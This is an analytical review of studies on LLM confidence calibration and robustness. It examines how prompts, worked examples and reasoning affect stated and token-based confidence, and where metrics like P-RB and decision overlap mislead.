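Worked examples can raise a token score by fixing the form of the reply, as can an instruction to give only a short guess. Examples that include confidence scores could also pull the model's stated confidence toward those scores. If three examples end with "Confidence: 95%", "95" becomes a likely continuation whatever the fourth question is. One could measure this anchoring by changing only the confidence scores in the examples.

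Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested the effect of examples that contain only questions and answers. They used 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Phi, Gemma, Qwen and Mixtral families, and four sets of factual questions. Each model answered under four prompts:

- a request for a short guess and the probability that it is correct;
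- a request for the guess alone;
- a request to think step by step;
- a prompt with worked examples.

They compared verbalized confidence and token scores with several separate predictors. Like the predictor in the anode example, Calib-1 uses only the question and one model's answer. Calib-n uses several models' answers to the same question, so it can take account of any disagreement among them. APRICOT groups similar questions and learns to predict the model's accuracy on each group.

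The table averages the results for the five largest models on NQ, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Verbalized confidence is available only under the first prompt, where its average ECE was 0.45.

| ECE | Guess and probability | Guess alone | Reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Token score with Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
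| APRICOT | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Calib-1 (focal loss) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Calib-n (cross-entropy loss) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

(The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. Focal loss gives more weight to answers that the predictor gets badly wrong.)

Xia and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, but the figures they report appear to be averages of unsquared gaps. An average squared gap can't exceed the Brier score, yet the token score for Gemma2-27b under the first prompt has an ECE of 0.445 and a Brier score of 0.417.

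Worked examples reduced the token score's error by more than a third. They also raised accuracy, and an overconfident score becomes better calibrated when accuracy rises, even if the score stays the same. How the scores ranked the answers suggests that they didn't become more informative. Xia and colleagues measured the ranking with the area under a curve that relates accuracy to the share of questions answered. For the token score, the area fell from 0.70 under the first prompt to 0.60 with worked examples, although higher accuracy should have raised it.

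Calib-1 changed in the opposite direction. With worked examples, its ECE doubled to 0.10 while its ranking measure rose from 0.61 to 0.70. So whether examples improve confidence scores depends on the method and the statistic. Xia and colleagues counted how often each prompt came out best and concluded that worked examples helped the separate predictors most, but this count combines calibration and ranking.

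They also plotted calibration error against accuracy over all combinations of model, prompt and question set. The errors of verbalized confidence and token scores fell as accuracy rose, with or without Platt scaling, as happens when confidence stays high on both hard and easy questions. The errors of APRICOT, Calib-1 and Calib-n stayed fairly constant as accuracy changed.

The comparison favors the predictors because they learned from graded answers to the same kind of question, about 2,000 for most of the question sets. Xia and colleagues also seem to have trained a new predictor for each prompt. Such a predictor learns how often the model is right under that prompt. The result therefore shows that collecting new grades can restore calibration after a change of prompt, but not that an old predictor would have stayed calibrated. Platt scaling could also be fitted to such grades, but it still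 left an ECE of 0.17 to 0.28. A well-fitted correction should bring the average score close to the accuracy, so these errors may partly reflect a poor fit. The plot also mixes differences between prompts with larger differences between models and question sets, so it can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to write long reasoning before every answer. These reasoning models explore alternatives, check results and revise earlier steps, which models given step-by-step prompts in 2023 rarely did. Their confidence therefore has a better chance of responding to what happens during the reasoning.

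*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Every model had to reason about the question and then about its confidence before choosing one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models were better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical results in every column of the results table, which looks like a copying error. Without these two models, the count is 21 of 24.

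The likely error also affects the most direct test of a prompt change, which compares Qwen3's answers with and without long reasoning. This comparison would keep the model's weights fixed, while the others change the training as well as the reasoning.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was about 11 points lower with reasoning, a somewhat larger drop than in accuracy.

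*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), however, found that small reasoning models were generally worse calibrated than ordinary ones on factual questions. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B and two reasoning models from the same family. R1-Distill was trained on reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model, and Skywork was made by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning. The first two columns below come from Yoon and colleagues and the last two from Zeng and colleagues.

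| | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | FreshQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5 | 72% | 52% | 35% | 5% |
| ECE, Qwen2.5 | 0.129 | 0.297 | 0.438 | 0.623 |
| ECE, R1-Distill | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.483 | 0.702 |
| ECE, Skywork | 0.052 | 0.219 | 0.442 | 0.624 |
| AUROC, Qwen2.5 | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| AUROC, R1-Distill | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.611 |
| AUROC, Skywork | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.615 |

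On each question set, the three models' accuracies lie within 5 points of each other. The reasoning models rank their answers better on three sets and about equally well on SimpleQA. The studies disagree about calibration, and question difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill rarely gave a confidence below 55%. Such a model can be well calibrated on questions it gets right 73% of the time, but not on questions it gets right 7% of the time.

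The prompts differed too. Yoon and colleagues made R1-Distill and Skywork reason explicitly about their confidence, which these models rarely did unprompted, while Zeng and colleagues used a simpler request. Zeng and colleagues also calculated calibration only on the questions that a model attempted. On the two factual sets together, the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, declined to answer 2,492 questions and R1-Distill only 76. If Qwen2.5 declined the questions it was least likely to get right, its ECE leaves out hard questions that R1-Distill's includes. The drop in refusals is also a change in how the model expresses uncertainty, which ECE does not measure.

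Zeng and colleagues' results on mathematics partly repeat the 2023 pattern. On 60 AIME competition problems, each asked five times, DeepSeek-V3 was right 23% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 68%. The ECE fell from 0.570 for V3 to 0.136 for R1. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.80 for V3 and 0.82 for R1, so average confidence probably hardly changed while accuracy almost tripled. But the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.94, which means R1's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than V3's did. GPT-3.5 had shown no comparable improvement.

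Skywork's confidence did move with accuracy. On the same problems, its accuracy was 14 points lower than R1-Distill's, and the sum of its accuracy and ECE was 20 points lower. Its ECE was therefore lower (0.183 against 0.240), even though it made more mistakes.

### Which part of the reasoning affects confidence?

Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill and let the model answer again from the edited text. This changes the context without changing the model, and the accuracy hardly moved, so it is close to a controlled test of how the preceding text affects stated confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA:

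| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing words of doubt more than doubled the calibration error but raised the AUROC. The AUROC rose because the model then gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and those at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not. So the words of doubt affected the level of confidence, but the model could still separate right answers from wrong ones without them.

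Removing the alternatives, which left only the steps that supported the final answer, caused the largest error. The model had lost real evidence about how close the other answers were, and a person who reads a one-sided argument may also become too confident. The change in confidence is therefore easier to defend than a reaction to a reworded instruction. This may also explain why step-by-step prompts did so little for stated confidence in 2023, since if a model writes only the reasoning that leads to its first idea, the text contains no evidence against that idea.

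GPT-4.1 edited the doubts and alternatives. The researchers checked 100 edited examples of each kind and found that more than 90% met their criteria. Since an alternative often begins with words like "maybe", the two kinds of edit probably overlap.

Worked examples can also elicit this kind of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of reasoning by R1-Distill. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and the AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so the improvement came mostly from changes in confidence. If the examples included R1-Distill's confidence scores, as complete replies would, the model may have copied the range of those scores as well as the way of reasoning. Examples with the same scores but linear reasoning would separate the two effects.

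The gains also depend on the baseline. All three ordinary models had a lower AUROC in this experiment than in the main comparison. With the examples, Qwen2.5 reached 0.696 on NonambigQA, above its baseline of 0.658 in this experiment but below the 0.720 it reached without examples in the main comparison.

### Does more reasoning make a model more confident?

In the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested, calibration improved as the reasoning progressed. They cut the reasoning off after each tenth and made the model answer. On NonambigQA, the Brier score, where lower is better, fell steadily for the reasoning models, while the ordinary models had their best score before any reasoning. But adding "Wait" to make the model continue past the natural end of its reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration further.

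Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning can make a language model overconfident. In their account, the first few steps commit the model to a hypothesis, and each later step tends to agree with it. If the model treats this agreement as evidence, its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same as after the first steps. They predict that calibration error first falls and then rises as the reasoning budget (the limit on how much the model can reason) increases.

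Their experiment doesn't support this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B trick questions from a set of 47, under budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The ECE kept falling over the last three budgets, from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. Only 574 of 1,368 replies were valid, and they report results for the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning.

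The commitment argument may still apply to some models, but it has to account for a model that changes its answer. Zeng and colleagues found that models tended to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. If length alone raised confidence, the opposite would happen. This is only a correlation, though, and it may arise because models probably reason less about easy questions, where high confidence is justified.

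Confidence during reasoning can also be tracked through the model's activations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divides long reasoning into pieces that each end in an intermediate answer, and trains a probe on the activations to predict whether that answer is correct. The probe was accurate even on kinds of examples it hadn't been trained on. Stopping once the probe was confident enough made the reasoning more efficient, so the models had often continued after reaching an answer that the probe could already identify as correct.

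Training can also set different targets for confidence at different points in the reasoning. *CALIBER* trains confidence stated before reasoning to match the success rate over a group of attempts, and confidence stated afterwards to match whether the single answer is correct.

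## Which methods stay steady when only the wording changes, and does their steadiness mean anything?

Replacing "Answer the question with minimal words" with "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question" gives no new evidence about whether a model's answer is correct. Xia and colleagues tested whether confidence scores stay steady under changes this small. They wrote ten instructions that all ask for a short reply, five beginning with "Answer" and five with "Provide", and kept the question's wording the same. They applied ten confidence methods to 11 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families, on four sets of factual questions (SciQ, TriviaQA, NQ and PopQA).

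This is an easy test because every instruction already fixes the form of the reply. The token score can therefore change much less than it could when Kim and Kang went from a bare question to full instructions.

### Measuring steadiness

Xia and colleagues' metric, P-RB (for prompt robustness), is one minus the average standard deviation of an answer's scores across prompts:

$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}\big(\{f(y_i, x_i, t_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

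For the question about the anode, Qwen2.5-14B's token score ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 across the ten instructions. The standard deviation is about 0.08, so this question alone would give a P-RB of 0.92. P(True) was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and a P-RB of 0.5. Scores between 0 and 1 can't vary more than that, so P-RB runs from 0.5 to 1. A method that drew a random number for each of ten prompts would get about 0.73.

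The metric is related to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of robustness. If an answer's scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, they all lie in an interval of that width. Their standard deviation is largest when half of them sit at each end, because every score is then $\varepsilon/2$ from the mean. No question can exceed this, so neither can the average:

$$\text{P-RB} \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

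A method that stays within a tolerance of 0.1 must therefore have a P-RB of at least 0.95. But a P-RB of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that a method stays within that tolerance. If nine questions in ten have constant scores and the tenth has a score of 0 under half the prompts and 1 under the rest, the average standard deviation is 0.05 and the P-RB is still 0.95.

### Most methods look robust

These are the P-RB values for six of the methods, averaged over models:

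| | SciQ | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Separate predictor (Calib1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Probe on the question (P(IK)) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Token score (sequence likelihood) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

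The other four methods all score 0.98 or 0.99. SAPLMA scores below 0.95 on every question set, while the token score and P(True) are close to 0.95.

The paper's abstract warns that methods with good calibration or ranking may not be robust to prompt variations, but its results section concludes that all the methods score high on robustness. (The introduction also mentions only five methods and nine models, which looks like a remnant of an earlier version.) With a tolerance of 0.1, the table supports the warning for SAPLMA and, less clearly, for the token score and P(True).

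A high average can hide large failures on individual questions. On a TriviaQA question about the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral-123B's stated confidence was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five. Verbalized confidence had an average P-RB of 0.985 on TriviaQA, so at most 3% of cases can be this bad, though 3% would still be many answers for a system that handles thousands of questions a day.

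### What counts as the same answer?

P-RB compares only prompts that left the meaning of the answer unchanged. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer meant the same as the one from the default instruction, and dropped the prompts whose answers didn't. They kept 86% of the prompts on SciQ and 88% on TriviaQA, but 70% on NQ and 64% on PopQA.

By definition, the metric ignores confidence in cases where the reworded instruction changed the answer, which happened more than a third of the time on PopQA. These are probably the cases where the model was least sure. If only one prompt remains for a question after this exclusion, the standard deviation is zero, so the question counts as perfectly robust unless it is excluded too.

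The surviving answers have the same meaning but not always the same wording, and the wording can affect the score. Calib1, the separate predictor, doesn't take the instruction as input, so identical answers should get identical scores. Yet its scores for the anode answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.78, so the answers must have differed slightly, perhaps in the article before "anode".

P(IK) doesn't use the answer, so only the instruction can have moved its score for the anode between 0.88 and 0.95. The token score and SAPLMA depend on both the instruction and the answer's wording, and P-RB doesn't separate their effects.

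The jumps in P(True) are harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues describe the P(True) prompt as containing the question and the proposed answer. If it contained nothing else, a small change to the answer instruction affected the score only by changing how the model phrased "the anode", and that change in phrasing caused the difference between 1.00 and 0.00.

### Rewording the confidence request

Verbalized confidence does well in the table partly because the main test does not reword the confidence request. If the new instruction produces the same answer, the second message asking for the probability is also the same.

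Xia and colleagues therefore ran another test that varied only the second message, using seven versions of it. Three asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, and 0 to 10), two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose one of 13 phrases, either from a plain list or from lettered options.

| P-RB of verbalized confidence | Answer instruction reworded | Confidence request reworded |
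|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.990 | 0.928 |
| TriviaQA | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| NQ | 0.985 | 0.907 |
| PopQA | 0.984 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.986 | 0.913 |

The average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087, which is too much for a tolerance of 0.1. By this measure, verbalized confidence is less steady than the token score or P(True) was in the main test, although the comparison isn't quite fair because these changes of wording are bigger.

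Some of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. A model that always chose the top of each scale would score 1.00 on the five numerical requests and 0.95 on the two with phrases, giving a standard deviation of 0.023. But the conversion can't explain most of the 0.087 unless the models also used the middle of the list differently.

Scores tended to be more highly correlated when two requests differed only in scale or in a single word than when one asked for a number and the other for a phrase. Larger models were more consistent. This agrees with the earlier evidence that changing the format matters more than changing a few words. However, one of the supposed single-word changes, the request for "certainty", also changes the scale from 0 to 1 to 0 to 10.

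### Steady because it ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues simulated a method that scores answers only by the difficulty of their question. It ignores both the prompt and the answer, so its P-RB would be perfect.

One can work out its Brier score and AUROC by hand. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer to a given question is correct, and suppose that $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulated method gives every answer to the question the score $p$. Its Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 1/6. Among correct answers, high values of $p$ are overrepresented, with density $2p$. Among wrong answers, the density is $2(1-p)$. The chance that a correct answer has the higher score is then

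$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83,$$

where $2p - p^2$ is the share of wrong answers that score below $p$. AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, so a method can get 0.83 without reading any answer.

P(IK) is a real method very like this. It ignores the answer too, yet its AUROC on PopQA is 0.82.

To detect methods of this kind, Xia and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled ten answers to each question, which GPT-4o grouped by meaning. (Two human annotators approved 97.5% and 96.5% of the groupings they checked.) They then computed two metrics:

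- A-STB, for stability, is one minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group. It is high if answers with the same meaning get similar scores.
- A-SST, for sensitivity, compares the largest group with the smallest. With $\Delta(G, H)$ for the average difference in confidence between an answer from group $G$ and one from group $H$, it is the average over questions of

$$\big|\Delta(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - \Delta(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\big|.$$

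A high A-SST means that the score changes more when the meaning of the answer changes than when only its phrasing does.

| | A-STB, SciQ | A-SST, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | A-STB, PopQA | A-SST, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Token score | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
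| Calib1 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Token score with Platt scaling | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Hidden score | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Boosted probability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| P(IK) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

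(Boosted probability is a variant of the token score. The attention score and hidden score each reduce the model's internal state to a single number and convert that to a confidence.)

Methods whose scores change with what the answer says also tend to change with its wording and with the instruction. SAPLMA, P(True) and the token score have the highest sensitivity (A-SST) and the lowest P-RB. Over all combinations of model, method and question set, P-RB and A-SST have a Kendall correlation of −0.47, so in a random pair of results, ignoring ties, the one with the higher P-RB has the lower A-SST about 73% of the time.

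The trade-off isn't inevitable. For GPT-4o, P(True) scored higher than verbalized confidence on both P-RB (0.976 versus 0.962) and A-SST (0.226 versus 0.109). Its A-SST was the highest of the five methods tested on that model.

A high A-SST is not always a good sign either. A simulated method that gives a confidence of 0 or 1 at random, according to the question's difficulty, has an A-SST of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ. The metric averages the absolute difference for each question, so random differences add up instead of canceling out. But the random method's stability is only 0.72, compared with 0.97 for P(True), so noise explains little of P(True)'s sensitivity.

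A-SST also doesn't measure whether confidence moves in the right direction. Llama-70B gave several answers when asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 in both "Concave lens" and "Concave". These confidences result in a perfect 1.00 for both stability and sensitivity.

A better sign is that some methods respond more when the two groups of answers differ in correctness. Averaged over the question sets, the A-SST of P(True) was 0.23 when both groups were right or both were wrong, and 0.35 when only one was right. For SAPLMA the figures were 0.17 and 0.27. For verbalized confidence they were 0.084 and 0.089, so a difference in correctness had almost no effect. Kim and Kang's experiment with supplied answers is consistent with this pattern.

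### Steady because the scores are squeezed together

Platt scaling makes the token score look much more robust without adding any information. On SciQ, it raised P-RB from 0.94 to 0.99 and left the AUROC at 0.68. In the anode example, the raw scores ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 and the scaled ones from 0.73 to 0.75. Squeezing the scores into a narrower range shrank every difference, including those between answers with different meanings, and A-SST fell from 0.17 to 0.04.

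Any method can improve its P-RB this way. Replacing each score $c$ with $0.5 + 0.1(c - 0.5)$ moves all the scores to between 0.45 and 0.55 and raises a P-RB of 0.90 to 0.99. P-RB doesn't account for how widely a method's scores range across questions, although a standard deviation of 0.01 across prompts is small if they range from 0 to 1, but not if they range from 0.73 to 0.75.

The attention score is perhaps the best example of a steady but nearly useless score. On SciQ it had a P-RB of 0.99 and an ECE of 0.02, the lowest of the ten methods, but an AUROC of only 0.55. A developer who looked only at calibration and robustness would choose it over SAPLMA, which had a P-RB of 0.89, an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.75.

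### Saturation as false robustness

Scores can also bunch together because the model almost always says it is certain. Matta and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with sampling agreement, which Xia and colleagues left out. They took 1,500 facts from ParaRel, a collection with several phrasings of each fact, and used two phrasings per fact. They sampled 16 answers to each phrasing from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and computed the agreement separately for each phrasing. They measured the ranking on questions from SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions.

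| | Average change between paraphrases (ParaRel) | AUROC (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.025 | 0.559 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.163 | 0.825 |

Verbalized confidence moved less than a sixth as much, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues attribute its steadiness to saturation, since nearly all the stated scores were close to 1.

Simple arithmetic shows how little steadiness is worth when scores are this high. Suppose an answer gets the score $a$ under one wording and $b$ under another. Neither can exceed 1, so the difference can't be larger than the two shortfalls from 1 combined:

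$$|a - b| \le (1 - a) + (1 - b)$$

If confidence averages 0.9875 under both wordings, the average change is at most 0.025, even if the few facts that get low confidence under one wording are entirely different from those that get it under the other. An average change of 0.025 is therefore compatible with low confidence falling on facts at random.

A saturated score can still be useful. Boosted probability also gave scores very close to 1 in the examples that Xia and colleagues print, often 0.99 or 1.00, yet its AUROC on PopQA was 0.86. Differences in the second or third decimal place can therefore be informative, but P-RB doesn't measure whether a change of wording preserves the order of the scores.

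The figure for sampling agreement also needs a correction, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate. If the most common answer to a question comes up 70% of the time under both wordings, the agreement rates measured from two sets of 16 samples will differ by about 0.13 on average. At 90% the difference is about 0.08, and at 100% it is zero. So much of the 0.163 could be sampling noise.

Matta and colleagues argue against this explanation. In six other models, they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, and the spread between paraphrases rose from 0.438 to 0.508. If the spread were pure noise, it should have shrunk by about half. But with four samples, the most common answer always has a share of at least 25%, which limits how far the scores can spread. With 16 samples that minimum is lower, so the scores have more room to spread. The test still suggests that wording has a real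 effect on sampling agreement in those models, though it doesn't show how much of the 0.163 in Qwen is real.

Verbalized confidence was less steady in other models. Matta and colleagues repeated the test on nine of them, using 35 facts with about six phrasings each, and measured the spread over all phrasings of a fact. For verbalized confidence, the spread ranged from 0.123 in Gemma-3n-E4B to 0.642 in LLaMA-3.3-70B. The spread over six phrasings is larger than over two, but on average at most three times as large, so Qwen's 0.025 would correspond to at most about 0.075. All nine models exceeded that. For sampling agreement, the spread ranged from 0.252 to 0.677, and seven of the nine models had a larger spread for sampling agreement than for verbalized confidence.

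Among the Llama models, sampling agreement became less steady with size. The spread was 0.252 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.280 for 3 billion, 0.498 for 8 billion and 0.625 for 70 billion. The smallest model is probably the steadiest because its samples disagree under every wording, so its scores are never very high and can't fall far. Its steadiness is therefore not good evidence that its knowledge is the most robust. Consistent with this explanation, the paper reports that the 3-billion model's samples were more varied than the 70-billion model's.

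### Steady on average, but not for single facts

Neither of the two studies checked whether paraphrases preserve a method's ranking of answers. Mahaut and colleagues checked this in 2024 for eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They reworded the statements and questions themselves and measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, but its baseline for a random ordering is the share of positive examples, while AUROC's is 0.5.

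No method's AUPRC changed much from one set of paraphrases to the next. The AUPRC of a probe that predicts from the question whether the model will answer correctly varied most, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points. Mahaut and colleagues therefore call all the methods robust to paraphrasing.

They then used a probe that judges whether a statement is true to examine individual facts. For many facts the score hardly changed across about eight paraphrases, but for others the standard deviation was as high as 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means roughly half the paraphrases scored near 0 and the other half near 1. The overall ranking can still stay steady if gains in rank for some facts balance losses for others.

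The probe was also the best method. Its AUPRC was on average about 0.3 higher than that of a score based on token probabilities. Xia and colleagues got a similar result two years later with SAPLMA, which had the best AUROC on three of the four question sets and the lowest P-RB on all four. They suggest that SAPLMA's scores change so much because it reads only the last token of the answer. For example, Llama-70B's answers "Concave lens" and "Concave" end in different tokens, and SAPLMA scored them 0.07 and 1.00.

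Translation changes a statement more than paraphrase does, but the probes still worked surprisingly well. Mahaut and colleagues trained them only on English statements, and they reached an AUPRC of 0.73 to 0.91 on French and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish, where guessing would give 0.5. Verbalized confidence and the probability of "Yes" did no better than chance in some of the Mistral models. For models with at least 40 billion parameters, the probe's scores for the same facts in different languages had rank correlations above 0.7. But the distributions of scores still differed significantly between languages, so a different share of French statements could pass a threshold chosen on English ones.

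### When small changes become different decisions

Deciding whether to trust an answer based on a model's confidence means turning the score into a yes or a no. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested how often such decisions survive a change of prompt. They used six methods to classify whether a model knew the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Then they added spaces or typos, shuffled the options, or placed one worked example before the question.

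Their main statistic measures how much the decisions under the two prompts overlap. Let $K$ and $K'$ be the sets of questions the model is said to know under the old and the new prompt. The statistic is the harmonic mean of the overlap $|K \cap K'| / |K \cup K'|$ and the same overlap for the questions the model is said not to know. This mean stays close to the smaller of the two.

Taking the harmonic mean of the two overlaps can make a method look very fragile. Suppose a method flags 100 of 1,000 questions as unknown under each prompt, and 40 of them are the same. It makes the same decision on 880 questions, or 88%. But of the 160 questions it flags as unknown under at least one prompt, it flags only 40 under both, an overlap of 0.25. The overlap for known questions is 840/960, or 0.875, and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.39. Both the 88% and the 0.39 are correct, but the 88% is less impressive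 than it looks, because two methods that each flagged 10% of the questions at random would agree on about 82%.

Real results show the same gap. One method offers the model an extra option, "None of the above", and counts the answer as unknown if the model picks that option. When Zhao and colleagues added spaces to the prompt for Mistral-7B, 93% of this method's decisions stayed the same, but the harmonic mean was 0.40. Another method asks the model whether it needs more information. With a worked example in the prompt, 79% of this method's decisions for Mistral-7B stayed the same, but the harmonic mean was 0.04. The example contained the reply that no more information was needed, and the model may have copied it.

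Zhao and colleagues also let the answers change, whereas Xia and colleagues kept them fixed. After the options were shuffled, Mistral-7B gave the same answer to only 66% of the questions that the token-probability method classified as known both times, and OLMo-2-7B to only 10%. A new answer can justify a new decision, so the shuffling results are weak evidence against the confidence methods. Adding spaces is a fairer test, because Mistral-7B then gave the same answer to 99% of the questions classified as known both times. The harmonic mean for the token-probability method in that test was 0.74.

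With a worked example, the token-probability method's decisions for Mistral-7B were among the most consistent and had a harmonic mean of 0.97. This result is also among the least reassuring, because the model changed its answer on about a third of the questions that the method classified as known both times. The method apparently classified the questions with little regard for which answer the model gave.

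### Near-perfect robustness and near-zero correlation

The published figures for verbalized confidence are hard to reconcile at first sight:

| | What changed | Same answer required? | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | answer instruction | yes, in meaning | P-RB | 0.99 |
| Xia and colleagues | confidence request | yes | P-RB | 0.91 |
| Matta and colleagues, Qwen | wording of the question | no | average change | 0.025 |
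| Matta and colleagues, nine other models | wording of the question | no | average spread | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Zhao and colleagues | spaces, typos, order of options, worked example | no | overlap of decisions | 0.31 to 0.76 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | number, label or bet | not stated here | rank correlation | −0.07 to 0.25 |

Differences in the models and prompt changes surely explain part of the disagreement. But using different statistics could produce it alone, even if they were computed from the same scores.

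Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states a confidence of 1.00 in 90 of them and 0.90 in the other ten. Under a new prompt the split is the same, but only one answer gets 0.90 both times. That is the overlap expected by chance, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. However, 82 answers keep their score and the other 18 move by only 0.10. The standard deviation of each answer's two scores is 0.009 on average, and the P-RB is 0.99.

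With a threshold of 0.95, the model counts as unsure about ten answers under each wording. The two groups share only one answer out of 19 distinct ones, an overlap of about 0.05. The same data therefore show near-perfect robustness, no correlation, and almost complete disagreement about which answers need checking.

Scores can also correlate perfectly across two prompts and still fail the P-RB test. If a new prompt lowers every score by 0.20, and the original scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.90, the correlation is 1 but the P-RB is 0.90, which fails the test for a tolerance of 0.1.

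## What experiment would reveal that a confidence method is fragile?

The same scores can look robust by one statistic and fragile by another, so a test needs a definition of failure before anyone runs it. A developer whose system releases answers scored at least 0.70 might call a confidence method fragile if rewording an instruction changes more than 2% of the release decisions. A team that reviews the least confident answers each day would look at the ranking instead. The four demands one might make of a method call for different comparisons:

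| Demand | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The same answer keeps its score | the scores of one fixed answer under all prompts |
| The answers keep their ranking | the order of the answers under each pair of prompts |
| The score is calibrated under each prompt | confidence with accuracy, one prompt at a time |
| The better method stays better | the difference between two methods on the same answers, under each prompt |

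One experiment can serve all four if it saves the full prompt, raw reply, extracted answer, score and grade every time.

### Questions and answers

A few hundred graded questions are enough to start with, and they should include some that the model usually gets wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee used 500 from each of five question sets. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set with ten options per question, their five main models got 16% to 29% right, and stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. On the four easier sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token score, so a test with only easy questions would have missed the problem.

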